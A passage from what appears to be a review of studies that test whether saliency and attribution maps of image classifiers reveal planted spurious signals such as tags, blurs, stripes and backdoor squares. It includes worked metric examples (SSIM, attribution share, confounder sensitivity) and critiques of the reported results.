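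*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, May 2026) returns to trained networks and simplifies the pictures instead. Its dataset places filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with the colour, size, angle and position of the shapes varied at random. All six classes share the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds do not occur in training, so the background can't predict the class and any attribution score on it counts as an error. Four kinds of network, including two recent designs, reached about 99 per cent accuracy.

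Domeniconi and colleagues say that one can "reasonably assume" that the networks' decisions depend on the same pixels as their answer key. This is sound for the background. Within the shape, Zhang and colleagues' objection still applies, since a network might recognise a square by its corners alone. Empty shapes raise the question of absent marks again. To tell an empty circle from a filled one, a network must use the pixels inside the outline, but attribution to those pixels would be scored as a mistake if the answer key covered only the outline. Domeniconi and colleagues also concede that their pictures lack the variety of natural scenes, and plan to add other kinds of objects and partly hidden ones.

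## Whether maps highlight a signal the tester already knows about

Once testers have shown that a classifier relies on a planted signal, they can check whether its attribution maps mark that signal. This is the easiest test of a map, because the testers know where to look and can choose images that contain the signal. Most commonly used methods pass at least roughly when the signal is a bright tag or a distinctive background, but they do much worse when it is a blurred background or thin lines. Some maps also mark a tag that the classifier ignores, so testers can't tell from the mark alone whether the classifier uses the tag.

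### Scoring a map against a known signal

In their 2020 and 2022 studies, Adebayo and colleagues compare each map with an ideal map by SSIM, a measure that Wang and other researchers introduced in 2004. A small window moves across both pictures, $a$ and $b$. At each position, the formula uses the two mean brightnesses $\mu$, the two variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}, \qquad C_1 = (0.01L)^2, \quad C_2 = (0.03L)^2$$

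The final score is the average over all positions. $L$ is the range of possible pixel values, and the two constants keep the formula stable where a window is dark or flat. If the values run from 0 to 1, the usual constants are $C_1 = 0.0001$ and $C_2 = 0.0009$.

Suppose the ideal map is uniformly 1 in some window. The window scores about $1/1.25 = 0.80$ if the attribution map is uniformly 0.5 there, but only 0.20 if it is uniformly 0.1. Random speckle with a standard deviation of just 0.03 in the attribution map halves the score of a window where the ideal map is flat.

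The score is 1 wherever both maps are completely dark, so a blank map can score highly when the signal is small. If a tag covers 1 per cent of an X-ray, the ideal map is dark almost everywhere. A blank map would match it in nearly every window and score above 0.9 without marking the tag.

Zhou and colleagues use the attribution share instead. For a region $F$ of an image with $D$ pixels, whose scores are $s_i$, it is

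$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

For example, a picture might have 16 pixels, four of which make up the region where the planted mark can appear. Those four pixels score 3, −2, 2 and 1, and the absolute scores of the other twelve add up to 8. The region's share of the total absolute score is $8/(8+8)$, or 50 per cent. A map that spread its score evenly would give the region 25 per cent, because it makes up a quarter of the picture. If the classifier uses nothing outside the region, the correct share is 100 per cent.

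Sun and colleagues propose two scores for their chest X-rays. They call the planted signal a confounder, and confounder sensitivity is the fraction of its pixels that are among the map's top 10 per cent. With $C$ for the signal's pixels and $T$ for the top tenth of the map,

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{|T \cap C|}{|C|}$$

A random map scores about 0.1. The score does not depend on what else the map highlights, since other parts of the image may also be useful for classification.

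Their second score compares the map of an image that contains the signal with the map of the same image without it. It is the normalised cross-correlation (NCC), which in its usual form is

$$\mathrm{NCC}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

The normalized cross-correlation (NCC) between two maps has a maximum of 1, reached when the maps are identical or differ only in overall brightness and contrast. Sun and colleagues evaluate only images whose predicted class changes when they add the signal. If the signal causes that change, the explanation should change too, so for a classifier that relies on the signal, a good method has a low NCC between the maps from before and after the signal is added.

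### Sky and bamboo

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 attribution methods on 190 pictures of birds against sky and dogs in bamboo. They scored the maps against a strict mask, the ideal map in which every background pixel is 1 and every animal pixel is 0. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, with Integrated Gradients the highest. The plain gradient scored 0.62, LIME 0.59 and Kernel SHAP 0.58.

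The other two methods scored close to zero. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores of a SmoothGrad map, got 0.063, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean, got 0.075. These low scores are probably due more to SSIM than to the methods. SmoothGrad itself got 0.63, and squaring changes the brightness of its map but not which pixels have the largest absolute scores. A pixel at a tenth of the maximum drops to a hundredth, so most of the background goes nearly black, while the strict mask is white there. Variance is also a squared quantity and would have a similar effect.

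Adebayo and colleagues also used a relaxed mask. They removed the animal from the picture, computed the map of the empty background with the same attribution method $E$, and used it to weight the strict mask:

$$m_{\text{relaxed}} = m_{\text{strict}} \odot E(x_{\text{background}})$$

All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this mask. Adebayo and colleagues take these scores as evidence that the maps identify the spurious background.

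The comparison is largely circular, because each method supplies part of the relaxed mask it is scored against. A method that ignored the classifier and only drew the edges in a picture would trace the same bamboo stems with and without the dog, so its map would agree with the relaxed mask everywhere except on the dog. If the dog filled a fifth of the picture and the agreement there were zero, the average would still be about 0.8. A method that reveals nothing about the classifier could therefore score in the reported range.

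The ranking supports the same conclusion. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared are the two worst methods on the strict mask but the two best on the relaxed one, where they score 0.98 and 0.89. Their maps, and the masks made from them, are probably dark nearly everywhere.

The relaxed scores show that adding an animal leaves the map of the background mostly unchanged. We would expect this if the classifier relies on the background, but also if the map depends mainly on the picture. The strict scores are better evidence, and they indicate a moderate match. Some of the mismatch may be correct, because Zhou and colleagues found that a classifier trained on these pictures could also recognise the animals alone.

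### A tag that the classifier uses and a tag that it ignores

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues separate these two possibilities by computing maps for spurious models and for normal models. Their known-signal measure (K-SSD) is the SSIM between a spurious model's map of an image with the signal, $x_{\text{spu}}$, and an ideal map $x_{\text{gt}}$ that marks only the signal:

$$\text{K-SSD} = \mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_{f_{\text{spu}}}(x_{\text{spu}}),\, x_{\text{gt}}\big)$$

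A variant called FAM-GT makes the same comparison for a normal model, which does not rely on the signal. A high value suggests that the method marks the signal even when the model does not rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind from different random seeds and averaged the results. The table lists K-SSD first and FAM-GT second for the hospital tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
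|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues call a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high; two random pictures score close to zero. They conclude that all four methods can reveal a visible tag to someone who knows about it. The tester has to use an image that contains the tag and ask for the map of the class that the tag goes with, which in the hand task is pre-puberty.

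The second number in each cell weakens the evidence from the first. A tester wants to know whether this particular classifier relies on the tag, so a normal model's map should look quite different from the ideal map for a spurious model. The largest gap between the two numbers is 0.21, for Integrated Gradients on hands, and the gap for SmoothGrad on knees is only 0.01. For the plain gradient on dogs, the normal models' maps resemble the ideal tag map more closely than the spurious models' maps do. The standard errors there are about 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain this.

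Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods appear to assign importance to the tag even when the model does not rely on it. SSIM alone doesn't quite prove this, because a nearly blank map would also get a high FAM-GT. The small gaps are a problem either way, because the score barely separates a classifier that uses the tag from one that ignores it.

The false alarm measure (FAM) compares the two models' maps of the same tagged image directly:

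$$\text{FAM} = \mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_{f_{\text{norm}}}(x_{\text{spu}}),\, E_{f_{\text{spu}}}(x_{\text{spu}})\big)$$

This measure ranges from 0.45 to 0.73 for the tag, and Guided Backpropagation has the highest value on all three datasets. It also has the best K-SSD in every case, so someone who compared methods only on spurious models would choose it. Its maps change little when experimenters reset a network's upper layers, which fits the idea that they depend largely on the picture. A tag has sharp, bright edges, so a method that responds to edges will highlight it for any classifier.

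### Stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues report similar findings for the striped pattern, with K-SSD between 0.59 and 0.89 on hand X-rays. The blurred background gave much worse results:

| K-SSD for the blur | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

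When the experimenters added the blur, the spurious models moved at least 85 per cent of test images into the target class, so the blur strongly affected their predictions. Even a tester who suspected the blur would have found little sign of it in these maps. FAM, which ranged from 0.33 to 0.73, was higher than K-SSD for every method and dataset, meaning that a spurious model's map of a blurred image looked more like a normal model's map than like the correct one.

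The paper's results for the blur on hand X-rays are not entirely consistent. Another table in its appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 on what appears to be the same measure. Adebayo and colleagues base their conclusions on the low figures, and they write that all methods struggled with the blur.

Part of the drop from tag to blur may come from the measure, SSIM. Sparse maps score well on a tag because its ideal map is mostly dark, but the same maps would score badly on a blurred background, where the ideal map is mostly bright. The size of the defect can't be the whole explanation, because the sky and the bamboo also filled the background and most methods scored around 0.6 on them against the strict mask. Those backgrounds have colours and textures of their own, whereas a blur mainly removes detail, so an attribution map would have to be bright where there is little to see.

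### How much of the score lands on the alteration

A mismatch measured by SSIM could be the fault of either the map or the ideal. Zhou and colleagues avoid most of this uncertainty with their relabelled bird images, because a classifier with over 95 per cent accuracy must be using the altered region. They tested Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. For each of their 100 classifiers, they used one of five image alterations: a blurred periphery, a dimmed centre, a vertical stripe of shifted hue, a vertical stripe of random pixels, or a watermark. The altered region's share of the attribution should be close to 100 per cent for every classifier, whatever the region's size.

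None of the five methods consistently came close. SHAP did best, placing on average 69 per cent of its score in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. An even spread would have placed 40 per cent there. We can convert this to brightness per pixel:

$$\frac{0.69 / 0.40}{0.31 / 0.60} \approx 3.3$$

On average, a pixel inside the region scored about 3.3 times as high as one outside it, a difference a reader might well notice. But nearly a third of the total score went to pixels that contained no information about the label, and anyone who didn't already know where the signal was could have taken them for part of the explanation.

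The average also hides large differences between alterations. A method that found one kind fairly well could miss another, which is why Zhou and colleagues consider SHAP hard to trust on ordinary data. Maps often revealed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the classifier predicts "negative" by default unless it detects a watermark, so no particular place stands out in a negative picture. They add that a method such as LIME can easily hide an existing watermark but can't easily create a missing one. A tester who examines only negative pictures could therefore be misled about the reason for the prediction.

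They then tracked the attribution share during training. A classifier that becomes more accurate on the relabelled pictures must be relying more on the alteration, so the share should rise with accuracy. SHAP maps of watermarked pictures showed this pattern most consistently. For the other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was weak or noisy.

In another 100 runs, Zhou and colleagues varied how visible the alteration was while keeping its region fixed. For example, the watermark's font size ranged from 7 to 15 pixels, and the share of randomly replaced pixels from 2 to 10 per cent. If the classifier uses the alteration, a good map should be equally clear at every level. SHAP again did better on more visible watermarks, and no other combination had a consistent trend. SHAP's trend is a problem because people can often spot a large watermark without help and need the map most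 for a faint one.

### When the bird is informative too

The results so far are for random labels, where the bird doesn't help predict the label. Zhou and colleagues also trained classifiers on partly randomized labels, keeping each original label with a probability $r$ between 0.5 and 1. Their standard for these classifiers is the Shapley bound, which says the altered region should receive at least $1.5 - r$ of the credit.

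Take $r = 0.8$ and a perfect classifier that could reach 80 per cent accuracy from the original contents alone. The Shapley values are 0.35 for the altered region and 0.15 for the rest, so the region's share is 70 per cent. If the classifier could reach only 60 per cent from the original contents, the values would be 0.45 and 0.05, and the share would be 90 per cent. Any share from 70 to 100 per cent is thus compatible with the standard at $r = 0.8$. For a classifier with accuracy $p$, the lower limit becomes

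$$\frac{2p - r - 0.5}{2p - 1}$$

At $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.8$, it is $0.6/0.9$, or about 67 per cent, so a small loss of accuracy makes little difference.

With watermarks, SHAP's attribution share clearly fell as $r$ rose. The gradient's share also stayed near the predicted range, but only for pictures that contained the watermark. Zhou and colleagues did not find the trend for the other alterations, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values. It also didn't seem to matter how easy the two species were to tell apart, though the bird should get more credit when they are easy to tell apart.

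This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it may appear. Both the bound and SHAP are Shapley calculations, but the bound divides the classifier's accuracy over all pictures between two regions, while SHAP divides one output for one picture among its features, so the results need not agree. The random-label experiment is a fairer test, because no sensible way of dividing the credit would give a third of it to irrelevant pixels.

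### SHAP on chest X-rays

Sun and colleagues judged SHAP much more favourably. They compared it with Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME and Gifsplanation, which explains a prediction by generating altered versions of the image. SHAP came closest to the ideal combination of high confounder sensitivity and low NCC. They recommend using it to check ordinary trained networks for spurious correlations, although Attri-Net, the network with built-in attribution maps, gave more balanced results.

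SHAP did extremely well on the hospital tag and struggled with the bright vertical lines. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the patches that their version of SHAP hides and reveals. A tag is small and compact, so one patch is likely to cover it completely. A thin line probably crosses many patches that contain mostly ordinary tissue. Hiding one of these patches removes only a short piece of the line, and if the patch gets a high score, the map highlights the tissue as well.

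Guided Backpropagation had about the same confounder sensitivity whether or not the training data contained the signal. This is consistent with its high false alarm scores on hands, knees and dogs. The prediction-flip filter is poorly suited to cleanly trained classifiers, so the comparison is imperfect, but one would still expect sensitivity to rise as more of the training images contained the signal.

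### Whether maps follow growing reliance

A map that marks every tag can pass a test on a single classifier, but it is less likely to pass if the tester watches the classifier learn to use the tag. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, built two tests on this idea using backdoors, which are small patterns planted in some training images along with a target label that the experimenters choose. The pattern was a white square in the lower right corner of 5 per cent of the training images.

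In the first test, He and colleagues save the classifier at intervals while it learns the backdoor. They show each saved version the same marked image and record two values: the probability of the target label, and how much of the square the map's top 10 per cent of pixels cover. If the map reflects how much the classifier relies on the square, the two values should rise together, with a Pearson correlation close to 1. In one example, the correlation was 0.979 for the gradient and 0.607 for LIME.

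In the second test, the classifier stays the same while the visible part of the square grows from 10 to 100 per cent of its pixels. In one example, Integrated Gradients scored 0.948 and the gradient scored −0.880, as the gradient covered less of the square when more of it was visible. Saturation may be the cause, since small changes to the square have little effect on the target label's probability once it is near its maximum.

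A third test uses no planted signal and compares changes in the map with changes in the training loss. Averaged over all three tests, Integrated Gradients scored 0.82 on handwritten digits and 0.62 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. A smoothed and squared version scored 0.86 and 0.71. Occlusion, which slides a square over the image and records how far the class probability drops, scored 0.75 and 0.71. LIME and Kernel SHAP did worst on the larger photographs of Tiny ImageNet. The planted square there was 8 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, so it covered 0.13 per cent of the area, compared with 1.6 per cent in the small photographs. With other patterns on CIFAR-10, LIME and Kernel SHAP were among the best methods in the second test, so the ranking partly depends on the signal.

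The first test is the more convincing of the two that use a planted square, because its image never changes, so an edge detector would produce the same map each time and show no trend. In the second, the image changes, and an edge detector would mark more of the square because more of it was there. Both tests rely on correlation, which ignores the size of the change, so a map whose coverage rose only from 2 to 6 per cent in step with the probability would get a perfect score, though a reader would hardly see the square in it.

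These results are more encouraging than the weak trends Zhou and colleagues found, but the two studies overlap less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues did not test Integrated Gradients or Occlusion. Their version of SHAP, a close relative of Integrated Gradients, did follow the classifier's growing reliance on a watermark, which is also a compact mark with sharp edges.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) varies the amount of contamination instead of the stage of training. Its classifiers separate horses from zebras, with a watermark on a varying share of the training images. The method sorts each picture's contents into 12 kinds of segment, one of them the watermark, and ranks them by average attribution. When a quarter of the images had the watermark, its average rank was already about 2.3, although it changed accuracy by only 3.6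 per cent. As contamination increased further, the accuracy change grew to 50 per cent, at which point the classifier was using only the watermark, but the rank moved only to 1.5. The rank is therefore useful for noticing a shortcut early but is a poor measure of its strength. The method also requires the tester to list the watermark as a segment in advance.

### Other recent tests with planted patches

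*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, presents the test as a classroom exercise. A classifier learns to associate a white square in the corner with the label "automobile". Its accuracy is 98.0 per cent on marked test images and 63.0 per cent on clean ones, while a classifier trained without the square scores 83.5 per cent on marked images and 86.5 per cent on clean ones. For marked images, the brightest point falls on the square in 96 per cent of gradient maps and 100 per cent of Grad-CAM maps.

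On clean images, the peak still lands in the empty corner 56 per cent of the time for the gradient and 92 per cent for Grad-CAM. The textbook attributes this to the classifier still relying on the corner internally, which is plausible because, for this classifier, an empty corner is evidence against "automobile". But the textbook recommends some scepticism, because other things in the image may attract the gradient.

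*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that scores groups of pixels that jointly affect the output. A segmentation program helps to form the groups, and it might steer the map towards meaningful objects and so hide a shortcut. To check this, Mehrotra and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits with a decoy patch that predicts the label, and the map marked the patch. They show this in a picture and give no score, so the test illustrates that the method can find a patch, but doesn't establish how often it would or whether it would also mark a patch that the classifier ignored.

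### Why the verdicts differ

The studies disagree most obviously about SHAP, partly because they use the name for different methods. Zhou and colleagues used GradientSHAP, which uses gradients and takes the test images as its baselines. Sun and colleagues used a version that hides and reveals patches. He and colleagues used Kernel SHAP, as did Adebayo and colleagues in 2020. These methods approximate the same kind of quantity in different ways, so a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

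Results also vary with the type of signal. They are best for compact, high-contrast marks such as tags and squares, provided the marks aren't too small for the method's patches, and worst for blurs and thin lines. Most real artefacts that a person would overlook are probably more like the blurs and thin lines.

The scores account for much of the rest. Consider a map of 224 by 224 pixels in which all 500 pixels of a tag score 1 and the other 49,676 have an even haze of 0.1. A reader who looked at it would see the tag at once. The scores do not agree about it:

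| Score | Result for this map |
|---|---|
| Position of the brightest pixel | Correct |
| Confounder sensitivity | 1.0, the maximum |
| Share of the top 10% of pixels that lie on the tag | About 10% |
| Attribution share | About 9% |
| SSIM with the ideal map | Below 0.05 |

Confounder sensitivity measures only whether the tag is in the top tenth of the map, so the haze doesn't affect it. The attribution share includes the haze over the whole picture, which adds up to ten times as much as the tag. SSIM compares the map with the ideal one window by window, and the match is poor because nearly every window has haze where the ideal map is dark. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* reports the percentage of top-scoring pixels inside its planted patch. That figure can't be high for a very small patch, because the top tenth of the map contains far more pixels than the patch does.

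This partly reconciles the findings of Sun and colleagues with those of Zhou and colleagues. Sun and colleagues measured whether a map includes the signal, while Zhou and colleagues measured how much of the map is about something else. A tester who already suspects a tag mainly needs the first measurement, but one who has no suspicion and must work out what the bright areas mean needs both. Neither score covers false alarms unless the experimenters apply it to a classifier that ignores the signal. This matters because Guided Backpropagation had the best scores on spurious models but was the most likely to mislead on normal ones.

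### Scores that assume the object matters

Many comparisons of attribution methods plant no signal and count a map as good if it highlights the object in the picture. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, include three such scores in a comparison of 15 attribution methods. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object's outline or bounding box. Top-K intersection measures how many of the K highest-scoring pixels lie inside that region. Relevance rank accuracy does the same, with K set to the number of pixels in the object.

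The ideal map of a dog in bamboo would score zero on all three, and a correct map of the snow-based wolf detector would also lose points on such measures. A developer who used these scores to choose a method for finding spurious backgrounds would favour methods that do this badly.

Kavak and Wachinger point out that such scores measure where a map is bright, not whether those pixels affect the output, and they report them alongside measures of faithfulness. Their results show why both are needed. Guided Backpropagation hit the object in 84 per cent of pointing games, compared with 71 per cent for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. Yet when they replaced random sets of pixels, Guided Backpropagation's attribution scores for those pixels had practically no correlation with the drop in the output. Deconvolution, a related method, hit the object 78 per cent of the time, and its correlation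 was also near zero. On ordinary photographs, where the object is usually in the middle and has strong outlines, a method can do well on location by tracing contours.

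## Whether maps reveal a signal the tester does not know about

Maps would be most useful to a tester who doesn't already suspect a defect. A tester who suspects that a classifier relies on hospital tags can paste one onto an X-ray and see whether the prediction changes, so she hardly needs a map. The engineer with the knee-arthritis classifier doesn't know that it relies on tags, and her own X-rays may not have any, for example because they come from a different hospital.

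Adebayo and colleagues describe two ways she could still discover the signal from maps. She might inspect an image that contains the signal and notice that the map marks it, or she might notice something wrong in the maps of images without it. The first depends partly on luck, because if 2 per cent of her images have a tag and she looks at 20 maps, there is a 67 per cent chance that she sees no tagged image. She would also need the map for the class that the tag goes with, and without a suspicion she has no particular reason to ask for it.

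Experimenters have looked for traces of the defect in the maps of clean images. They have also pooled maps over whole datasets, so that a signal in a small share of the images is more likely to stand out.

### Cause-for-concern scores

For clean images, Adebayo and colleagues use the cause-for-concern measure (CCM). It is the similarity between a spurious model's map and a normal model's map of the same image $x_{\text{norm}}$, which does not contain the signal:

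$$\text{CCM} = \mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_{f_{\text{spu}}}(x_{\text{norm}}),\, E_{f_{\text{norm}}}(x_{\text{norm}})\big)$$

If the two maps look the same, a person who sees only the spurious model's map cannot tell from it that the model relies on a spurious signal. A high score therefore means that the method does not reveal the signal. The table lists the score first for models that rely on the tag, then for models that rely on the blur.

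| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.32 / 0.23 | 0.42 / 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.41 / 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.64 / 0.71 |

Guided Backpropagation produces much the same maps of clean images whether or not the model has a planted defect, so these maps are unlikely to alert a tester to the defect.

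The other three methods are harder to judge. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods don't reveal an unknown tag either. But they describe a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, and by their own definition a low score is better, because it means that the spurious model's maps differ from the normal model's. All nine scores for these methods are lower for the blur than for the tag, which should make the blur easier to notice, yet Adebayo and colleagues write that all the methods did poorly on it.

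They also point out that the false alarm scores are typically higher than the cause-for-concern scores, and infer that the methods are more likely to raise a false alarm than to give a warning on clean images. The scores support a slightly different conclusion, which is that the two models' maps are more alike on tagged images than on clean ones in 11 of the 12 comparisons for the tag. A tester needs the reverse, because the two models behave most differently on tagged images. The maps are probably more alike on those images because both mark the bright tag.

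Without a baseline from pairs of normal models, we can't tell whether the low similarity scores are due to the defect. Two networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different gradients, even if they learn from the same data. If the maps of two normal models had a similarity of 0.38 on clean hand X-rays, the score of 0.37 between a spurious and a normal model would not be evidence that the tag had any effect. If two normal models scored 0.80, the drop to 0.37 would be clear evidence of the defect. Adebayo and colleagues trained five normal models for each setting, enough for ten such comparisons, but they report none.

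The engineer has one classifier and no normal model to compare it with, so she may not recognise even a clear trace of the signal. A map that is brighter on the left side of the joint than a normal model's map would be may still look sensible to her. A high CCM therefore rules out a warning, but a low one doesn't establish that the maps give her one. The user study by Adebayo and colleagues supports the pessimistic conclusion better. Participants who did not know about the signal failed to conclusively reject spurious models, whichever explanations they saw.

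### Training a detector to read the maps

A defect might affect maps in ways that people can't see. To test for this, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replace the human reader with a detector, a separate classifier that decides whether a map came from a spurious or a normal model. The Explainer Divergence Score is the detector's accuracy on maps from models not used in its training. Random guessing would score 0.5.

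For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models, each starting from different random weights. They trained the detector on maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each. They also split the images, using 80 per cent to train the models, 14 per cent to train the detector and 6 per cent to test it, so the detector was tested on both new models and new images.

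The score has its origin in information theory. Let $Y$ be 1 if the map comes from a spurious model and 0 if it comes from a normal one, with equal probability, and let $X$ be the map. The detector outputs a probability $f(X)$ that $Y = 1$, and training minimises its average cross-entropy loss. Measured in bits, this loss has two parts:

$$\text{loss} = H(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Y|X \,\|\, f(X))\big]$$

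$H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the kind of model that remains once the map is known. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the penalty for errors in the detector's probabilities. Before anyone sees the map, the uncertainty is exactly one bit, because the two kinds of model are equally common. Seeing the map reduces it by the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$. For two equally common kinds, this equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ between the distributions of their maps, so

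$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{spu}}, P_{\text{norm}}) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Y|X \,\|\, f(X))\big]$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 if spurious and normal models produce the same maps equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same map. The last term would be zero with an ideal detector, and the loss would directly measure how much the maps reveal. Cardozo and colleagues found that real detectors were rarely good enough for this, so they report accuracy instead.

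If the detector's accuracy on unseen models is reliably above 0.5, the maps must differ. An accuracy of 0.5 doesn't show that the maps contain no information about the defect, since the detector may have failed to find it, though Cardozo and colleagues interpret the score that way.

The planted signals were a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe near the left edge, and random noise over the whole image. The models had to name the shape in pictures from two artificial datasets, dSprites (flat shapes such as hearts and ovals) and 3dshapes (rendered solid objects). The maps came from Integrated Gradients. The next table gives the detector's accuracy on all test images and on the two groups of clean ones.

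| Dataset and signal | All images | Clean, class aligned with the signal | Clean, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Unlike the cause-for-concern scores, these results can't be explained by differences between random starting weights, because every model had its own starting weights and the detector was tested on models it had not been trained on. On these datasets, the defect detectably changes the maps of clean images, even images of classes unrelated to the signal.

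The trace can be invisible to a person. Cardozo and colleagues see nothing a person could use in the maps for clean 3dshapes images from the other classes, although the detector was almost always right. The detector may be using the overall strength of the maps. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and for the baseline, so if relying on the signal makes a model less confident about clean images, its maps for them will be fainter. A detector can measure this, but a person would miss it if the display rescaled each map to full brightness.

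The experiment doesn't show that maps can expose an unknown defect, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle. The detector learned from maps labelled "spurious" or "normal", and Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate detector for each signal. A tester who could build 70 models with the same fault as her own model would already know the fault, and could test for it directly. A more relevant experiment would train a detector on models that rely on a square and try it on models that rely on a stripe. If that worked, spurious models would have something recognisable in common, and a tester could use the detector without knowing the signal.

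### Why random maps scored above 0.96

Cardozo and colleagues also checked the SSIM measures with artificial maps. The models separate hearts from ovals, and the planted signal is a stripe. The "ideal" map of a normal model marks only the shape. The ideal map of a spurious model marks only the stripe when the image has one. On clean images of the stripe's class, it marks only the empty place where the stripe would be, and on clean images of the other class, it marks the shape. Random maps contain only noise, and noisy maps are ideal maps with noise added.

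| Maps | Detector accuracy | K-SSD | CCM | FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.82 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Noisy | 0.70 | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Random | 0.51 | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The detector's accuracy falls to chance for random maps, as it should, but the SSIM measures barely change. Random maps score 0.965 on the known-signal measure (K-SSD), although they reveal nothing. The ideal maps score 0.990 on the false alarm measure (FAM), although the two kinds of model produce entirely different maps for images with the stripe.

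These figures conflict with the scale Adebayo and colleagues use to interpret SSIM. They found a similarity below 0.00023 between two images of random Gaussian noise and below 0.005 for natural images, and concluded that 0.5 is well above chance.

The SSIM formula suggests an explanation. For two independent noise maps with the same mean and variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance is about zero and the brightness terms cancel, which leaves

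$$\mathrm{SSIM} \approx \frac{C_2}{2\sigma^2 + C_2}, \qquad C_2 = (0.03L)^2$$

The chance level therefore depends on how much the maps vary compared with $L$, the range of possible pixel values. If the pixels of a random map are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then $\sigma^2 = 1/12$. With $L = 1$, the formula gives 0.005. With $L = 255$, the usual range for stored photographs, it gives 0.997.

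| Comparison | Expected with $L = 1$ | Expected with $L = 255$ | Reported by Cardozo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map with random map | 0.005 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Random map with the dark part of an ideal map | Below 0.001 | 0.962 | 0.965 (whole map) |

The close match suggests that Cardozo and colleagues applied constants meant for values up to 255 to maps with values up to 1. This is an inference from the formula, but it would explain both high scores and the insensitivity to the ideal maps. If it is right, their check shows that SSIM can mislead under unsuitable settings but doesn't refute the 2022 scores.

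The formula also gives some reason to doubt the near-zero chance level, because that level comes from strong noise and many attribution maps are faint. With $L = 1$, two unrelated noise maps score 0.33 if their standard deviation is 0.03, and 0.82 if it is 0.01. Adebayo and colleagues describe the hand X-ray maps as quite faint, so a score of 0.37 could be far above chance or close to it. Finding out which would require comparing real maps from two normal models.

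### Maps that mark the place of a missing signal

The marker test in *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives an example of a trace a person could see. For 92 per cent of clean images, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell in the corner where the white square would have been. The figure for the gradient map was 56 per cent.

Both figures are far above chance, since the square is 5 pixels wide in a picture 32 pixels wide and covers 2.4 per cent of the area. A tester who looked at ten clean Grad-CAM maps would typically find the brightest point in the same empty corner in about nine of them. She could find this odd without knowing about the square. The textbook attributes Grad-CAM's advantage to averaging gradients over a whole grid, which smooths out noise at single pixels.

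The results of Cardozo and colleagues on dSprites fit this pattern. Their detector did much better on clean images of the class aligned with the signal than on clean images of other classes. Clean images of the aligned class lack the signal that the spurious model learned to associate with that class, and the model's map may reflect its absence.

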